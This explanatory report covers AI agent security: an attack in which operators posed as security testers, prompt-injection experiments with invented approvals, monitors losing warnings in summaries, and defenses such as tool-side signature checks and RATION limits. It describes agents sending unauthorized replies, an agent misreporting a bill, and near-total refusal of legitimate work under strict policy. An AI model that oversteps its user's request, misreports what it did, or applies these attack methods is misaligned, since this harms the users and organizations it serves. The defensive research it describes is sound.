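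Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted the account for another reason. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when other users can't get the same treatment. But Anthropic's 80–90% figure is the share of the work the model did, not the share of requests it accepted. Anthropic gave no refusal rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliably the pretext worked.

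Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the group wanted to be seen. Graham attributed the choice to Claude being especially good at programming and at working as an agent. Most of this criticism concerns how new and how autonomous the attack was. The attackers' false claim to be security testers would matter just as much in a less autonomous attack, although the evidence for it also comes only from Anthropic.

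### When an attacker supplies the context

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that the same difficulty affects agents that read other people's messages. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that statement is true but not if it is false. An agent that ignored every such statement would also ignore genuine approvals.

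Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what conditions it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply these five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by giving a false answer to any of them, for example by claiming an approval that nobody gave.

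The first experiment used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the recipient's AI assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two prompt injection detectors from Meta performed close to chance at telling the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 where 0.5 is chance. The detectors look for suspicious instructions, which these emails did not contain.

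The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3, an open model from the same company, after the user had asked only for a summary. It sent an unauthorized reply to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claim added only three or four percentage points. Both models failed mostly because they overstepped the user's request, whether or not the email contained the false claim.

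Deception mattered far more when the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the emails and revise them after each failure. The original emails had succeeded against the target, a second copy of Sonnet 4.6, in only 0.67% of cases. The new ones led it to send an unauthorized reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. A scenario counted as a success if any of up to 45 attempts worked, but the first email alone succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked on other models, including GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

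This is the study's most alarming result, but ordinary software could do much to prevent it. The attacker's most common strategy was to make it look as if the user had already approved the reply, which a mail system can check against what the user wrote. The test also ruled out the simple remedy of asking the user first, because the assistant was instructed to reply without asking whenever it judged a reply appropriate. When the attacker was told to use persuasion instead of invented approvals, it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against the older GPT-5.2, but some of those emails still contained invented approvals.

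Two further experiments involved no deception. In one, a user let an agent handle certain requests from a colleague, who then asked for something outside that permission. Sonnet 4.6 complied in 29.9% of cases when it had seen no earlier requests, and in 7.0% when it had seen legitimate ones. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

In the other, a colleague's email asked for an authorized task and for a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added one clear sentence saying that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

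### How far the impossibility argument goes

The "always" in the title rests on a short proof. Suppose an agent has checked everything it can, and two situations still look identical. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent acts. Because it can't distinguish the situations, $p$ is the same in both:

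$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{carries out the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} = 1$$

Any reduction in one error increases the other by the same amount. An agent that always refuses in such cases is never fooled, but it blocks every genuine request.

The proof is correct, but it applies only where two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown this for every system, and that a trusted verifier who tells the agent whether the action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity. Their broader conclusion depends on the prediction that attackers will keep finding claims that no available check covers. That seems likely for an agent with wide freedom to act, but much less likely for one that can only pay invoices matching a signed order.

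The equation also gives both errors equal weight, which a designer need not do. Let $q$ be the share of attacks among requests that look alike, $L$ the loss from carrying out an attack, and $B$ the loss from blocking a genuine request. Blocking is the better choice when

$$qL > (1-q)B$$

If one request in 100 is an attack, the agent should block a request when an attack would do more than 99 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. Under this rule, it could confirm a meeting on an unverified claim but hold a large payment. Holding the payment does little harm if someone can check the claim within the hour.

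The argument applies more strongly to a security tester's purpose, because no record shows what a person intends to do. Permission is easier to check. A penetration test is legitimate because the system's owner agreed to it, and the owner can put that agreement in writing.

### Reserving cyber abilities for vetted users

As models became better at finding and exploiting weaknesses, the laboratories began asking users to prove their identity. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this gave these organizations time to fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models.

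Anthropic now blocks some security work by default and lets professionals apply for fewer restrictions. As of late 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming weaknesses | Authorized penetration testing, developing attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
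| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show government identification, and organizations must supply their registration details. For Red Team access, a company's own testing team must also provide evidence of its security program and its testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized access together with the US government.

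Anthropic still monitors users after approving them. By default, it keeps their data and has people review activity that its automated systems flag. Some organizations are exempt from data retention, which leaves Anthropic less to investigate if its vetting was wrong. Every level still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent", although a careful attacker would not disclose that intent.

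OpenAI has a similar program with two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks and requires stronger verification. The application form for organizations includes an identity check and makes false information a breach of contract. OpenAI says on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

The 2025 operators could no longer get Red Team access just by claiming to work for a security firm. A state could still set up a front company, as the managers of one North Korean worker scheme did, or steal an approved account. Both take more time and leave more evidence than typing a false claim to a model. But approval covers a team rather than each request, so the model still can't tell whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test.

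Anthropic is also trying a method that depends less on trusting the user. Its partners can build Mythos 5 into products that return only a fixed kind of result, such as a suggested repair, without letting customers instruct the model directly. This suits routine defense, but a penetration tester needs more freedom.

### What vetting costs small teams

In AppSec Santa (2026), a security writer describes asking Claude about a malicious program that targeted Claude Code itself. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the question and pointed the writer to the verification program. Defense access now covers malware analysis and is open to individuals, so the writer would have a way to get help. Two days is still a long wait during an attack, and Anthropic warns that approved users may sometimes be blocked from permitted work.

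Independent researchers can't get Red Team access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm qualifies more easily if it has an accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. Without such proof, it must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, which excludes new firms and people who work alone. Work for clients needs separate approval. These rules favor established companies, even though a newcomer may be just as honest and have fewer other tools available.

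Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting an individual test one named system once its owner has confirmed permission. This would check for the permission that makes the work legitimate, instead of using the size of the tester's employer as a proxy.

Under OpenAI's contract, if someone uses a customer's approved credentials in violation of the terms, the customer also has to cover OpenAI's resulting costs from third-party claims, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A claim that a large company may be able to absorb might put a two-person firm with a stolen key out of business.

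## Approvals checked by the tool instead of the model

An agent may have confirmed who is writing to it but not whether anyone entitled to approve the requested action has done so. For example, vetting a security tester doesn't show that a system's owner has agreed to a particular test. The same problem arises with payments and deletions.

A designer can move the approval decision from the model to a *tool-side check*, a fixed test that the tool runs before it acts, whatever the model has concluded. For a consequential action, the test is whether there is a valid, current approval of exactly that action. A persuasive message can still change what the agent requests, but tone, job titles and display names don't affect the check.

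### A $100 reimbursement

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* uses the example of a $100 expense claim. An agent receives a message that the claim has approval, although the company's records show none. Three separate powers are involved:

- *Delivering* the message. Any agent along the route can pass on a claim of approval, whether or not it may approve anything itself.
- *Approving* the payment. Only certain people or services may do this, and each has its own secret signing key.
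- *Triggering* the payment. An agent with access to the payment tool can request the transfer.

An agent may hold several of these powers, but having one doesn't mean it has another. Ash, for example, treated someone who could deliver a message as if they could also approve a deletion.

When an agent requests the payment, the tool checks three things:

1. The signatures cover this claim, this action and this version of the record.
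2. The approval is still within its time limit.
3. The signatures come from a group of approvers that the company's policy accepts. Two signatures from one approver count once.

The tool verifies the signatures itself, so an agent can't get a payment approved just by reporting that someone signed. This works only if every way of moving the money goes through the check. An agent that could also log in to the company's bank through a browser could bypass it.

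### How many approvers an attacker needs

The *authority cut* is the smallest number of approvers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim past the check:

$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

Here $x$ is the action, $\mathcal{Q}_x$ is the list of groups that may approve it, and $|Q|$ is the number of approvers in a group. If only Ana can approve reimbursements, the only group is {Ana} and the cut is one. If any two of Ana, Ben and Carla can approve them, the groups are {Ana, Ben}, {Ana, Carla} and {Ben, Carla}, and the cut is two.

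The calculation assumes that the approvers' keys are independent and that honest approvers don't sign false claims. If Ana and Ben keep their keys on the same server, an attacker can get both signatures with one break-in, but the formula still gives two. Matching signals mislead a login gate in the same way when they all come from one stolen profile.

Two policies with the same cut can also differ in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each approver, that each approver is away 10% of the time, and that these events are independent.

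| Who must sign | Authority cut | Attacker can get a false approval | Enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Ana and Ben | 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| Any two of Ana, Ben and Carla | 2 | 0.73% | 97% |

Adding Carla gives the attacker three pairs to choose from, which almost triples the risk, but it also makes delays much rarer. A company that can tolerate a 0.73% risk would probably prefer the third policy.

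### What the models requested and what the tool did

The researchers gave four models false claims with invalid approvals, 240 cases for each model.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column has zeros because the tool is designed to reject every invalid approval. The middle column shows that without this check, Claude would have caused no harm in these cases, while Llama would have acted on more than half of the false claims.

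A live contest gives some evidence that such checks hold up against deliberate attacks. *APort Vault* (2026) reports that attackers made 879 attempts at the contest's top level to beat a payment check run by the tool, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

A task can continue after a refusal. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers showed the model the correct record, and it chose a safe next step every time. Without that help, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out. This is another reason to put the check on every route to the action.

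The tool can't check whether a properly signed claim is true. In another test, the researchers compromised some of the approvers and had them sign false claims. The tool carried out none of the falsely approved actions when the number of compromised approvers was below the authority cut, and all of them when it reached the cut. This result comes only from Llama, because Claude and Nemotron failed the behavioral tests for inclusion. A more cautious model might have declined to request some of the actions, but the tool would have accepted the approvals whichever model submitted them.

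If a reliable record exists, the tool can check it as well as the signatures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four fixed rules that read the current database before allowing a call. Most of the improvement in completed tasks came from one rule, which checked whether a cancellation was permitted. A payment tool could look up the record of the expense claim and refuse to pay if it showed no approval.

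### Credentials that change behavior without improving judgement

The researchers tested whether models would judge claims well enough if the messages carried better information about their source. They attached different labels to the same claims and asked three of the models what they would do. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim.

| Information attached to the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
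|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity of the source | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Outdated or out-of-scope credentials | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Metadata that gives no authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

Nemotron seems to benefit from the verified identity, but only because it became less willing to act, not because it got better at telling true claims from false ones. The rate at which it acted on true claims fell from 56.7% to zero. Metadata that should have made no difference then raised the rate to 83.3% for both true and false claims.

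An earlier experiment combined an authenticated identity with delegated authority to approve. This raised the share of false claims that Claude and Nemotron acted on by 33 to 42 percentage points, and the share of true claims by about the same amount. They were the only two models with valid results. Neither could see the underlying record, so they couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

### How a warning disappears along the way

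In some systems, a second model reviews each action before it runs. This monitor may see only a summary of what earlier agents wrote. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that the summary can keep a claim of approval but omit the warning that nobody has verified it.

Hu wrote 40 requests that would be legitimate with real approval and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data. In one version, a note attributed the approval to another agent and marked it as unverified. In the other, the note said only that the action was authorized.

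| Monitor | Approved with the warning | Approved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 99.5% |

Removing the warning affected seven other monitors less, mostly because they had ignored it when it was there. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the requests when the note contained no claim of approval and 99% when it contained one explicitly marked as unverified. All the monitors date from 2024 except the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the largest shift.

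The warning can be lost even if no attacker removes it. Five models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost the warning's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, and summarizers lost it in 10% to 13%. When Hu passed the requests through a summarizer and then a memory, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky ones, compared with 0% to 5% when the warning was intact.

A better summarizer kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but two monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often stated the approval as fact and mentioned at the end that verification was unavailable, so the monitor could miss that the caveat applied to the approval.

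Telling the monitors to accept only verified approvals removed the effect in two Qwen models but made it worse in a smaller one, and Llama began rejecting many requests that had verified approval. Hu instead recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data that each agent passes on unchanged, but did not build such a system.

A tool-side check makes it less dangerous for a summary to drop the warning. The agent may request the payment, but the tool will still find no signature.

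### Approving exactly the action that runs

A signature protects little if the approver was shown something other than what was signed. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) set two conditions for an approval: an attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed in a chat fails the first condition if others can write in the same chat. In one case from the *Agents of Chaos* study, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the stranger who had requested the reset.

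European payment rules already apply the second condition to people. The code that a payer enters works only for the amount and recipient the payer saw. *ActWithin* (2026) describes a similar check in the Agent Payments Protocol, a system for purchases by AI agents. A signed mandate fixes the recipient, amount, payment method and purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it. A user who won't be present can sign limits in advance, and the agent must then show that its purchase falls within them.

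Many products are less strict. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and were able to test in eight whether an action could change after it was approved. In four of those, it could. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security advisories in which an action went beyond its approval. In 12 of them, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action.

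The description an approver sees matters as much as the action to which the software binds the approval. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers for an email that a compromised agent had altered to send a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, but all refused it when separate software generated the description from the actual call. Across all the attacks, using software-generated descriptions raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study included no human approvers.

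### Counting what an agent does

An agent can also cause harm through many small actions that need no individual approval. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, describe a system from the AI search company Perplexity that limits what an agent can do over a whole task. It has three kinds of control:

- *Permitted tools.* RATION sorts the user's request into a category and allows only the tools that similar tasks have used.
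- *Explicit limits.* A language model extracts any limits the user stated, such as a particular recipient or a maximum amount, and ordinary software enforces them.
- *Running totals.* The software counts tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outside party, and tokens. It compares each total with past runs of similar tasks.

Whereas a login risk score combines its signals into one number, RATION gives each total its own threshold, set at the level that 95% of past runs stayed within. A call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a forbidden tool never runs. If a total exceeds its threshold, the system only holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. A threshold of 20 calls would rise to 30, 45, 67.5 and then about 101, so after four interruptions, an agent that kept insisting could make about five times as many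 calls as the original threshold allowed.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of tasks with prompt injections.

| Test suite | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Attacks succeeding, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
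| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

These are good results for a defense that reduces the agent's usefulness so little. Another defense, which filtered the agent's tools, also stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent then completed none of its tasks.

Most of the protection came from the fixed rules. On AgentDyn, the user's limits on individual calls cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals that the user had stated cut it to 9.1%. The list of permitted tools brought it to 5.9%, and the thresholds from past runs brought it to 1.4%. In the telecom part of DTap, those thresholds stopped no additional attacks.

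### An attacker who stays within normal behavior

Running totals can limit the size of an attack, but they can't detect a harmful action of ordinary size. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill without naming the account, and a forged bill lists the attacker's account. The agent makes one payment with a permitted tool, as it would in a normal run. The user stated no limit, so RATION has none to enforce. Its totals also cover one task at a time, so an attacker could take a small amount in each of many tasks.

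Du and colleagues tested RATION against attackers who knew about it and refined their text over as many as 200 runs per task. In the telecom tests, these attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time with one method and 15.7% with another, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. All of these successes came from altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. In one case, the agent looked up the right bill, received the correct figure of $75.89 and told the user $80. RATION missed this because every tool call was normal and it doesn't check the answer. Restoring the original descriptions cut both success rates to 1.2%.

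The electricity payment needs a rule about recipients, such as a list of approved accounts or a signature for each new one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend using rules to decide which actions are permitted and risk scores only to add safeguards. For example, a company might forbid sending personal data outside the company without explicit approval, and no risk score should override that rule. For actions the rules already permit, a high score can trigger a further approval or more detailed logging. *AIRGuard* (2026) likewise uses its risk estimate to treat actions more strictly, but the estimate can never permit an action that the user's task or the policy doesn't cover.

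If a low score could replace a missing approval, an attacker would only have to imitate normal behavior to get the payment.

### What approvals cost

Approvals take time, and people stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

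An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is large enough that asking a person about every command looks like a poor use of their attention, even though the study supports a product change Anthropic was making and developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Teams that switched to the classifier also completed about 25% more code submissions, although they may have differed from other teams in other ways. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so it can't replace a signature on a large payment.

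An attacker can exploit the user's fatigue by having the agent send many approval requests. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, this attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even against their own secure approval system, which limits the number of requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules written in advance with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action for approval, another reviewed only those that a model had flagged, and the third began by setting rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

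| | Approve every action | Model flags actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules did worst because 81% of its rules were set to "ask", which postponed the decision. When prompted, users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. The group's difference from the group that approved everything was statistically significant, but its difference from the model-assisted group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

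Strict approval requirements can also keep an agent from doing legitimate work. In one experiment from *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Claude operated under a policy that required two of three signatures. It rarely requested false actions, even when two approvers were compromised, but it also requested only 0.8% of the legitimate ones. A tool-side check can't fix this because it only checks actions the agent requests.

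### Actions no one thought to list

A fixed check enforces only written rules, so if the policy omits a requirement, the software "cannot enforce the missing rule" (*Agenra*, 2026). In Yan's study, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. All five were part of the user's task, but a harmful action outside the categories would also have run.

The safer default is to refuse anything unlisted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a check that does this, limits payments to an approved range, and treats its own errors as refusals. The four database rules in *Reason Less, Verify More* instead let the call through when they hit an error, to avoid blocking legitimate work. That may be reasonable for a search, but a payment tool should refuse the call if its check fails.

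Even if a system refuses unlisted tools, an agent can still use a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) distinguishes whether an action follows the rules, which software can check, from whether it does what the user wanted, which software can only estimate. For example, an agent might have a valid approval and stay within budget but book a flight to the wrong city. A clear approval screen gives the user a chance to notice the mistake if it shows the destination and the user hasn't seen so many prompts that day that they've stopped reading them.
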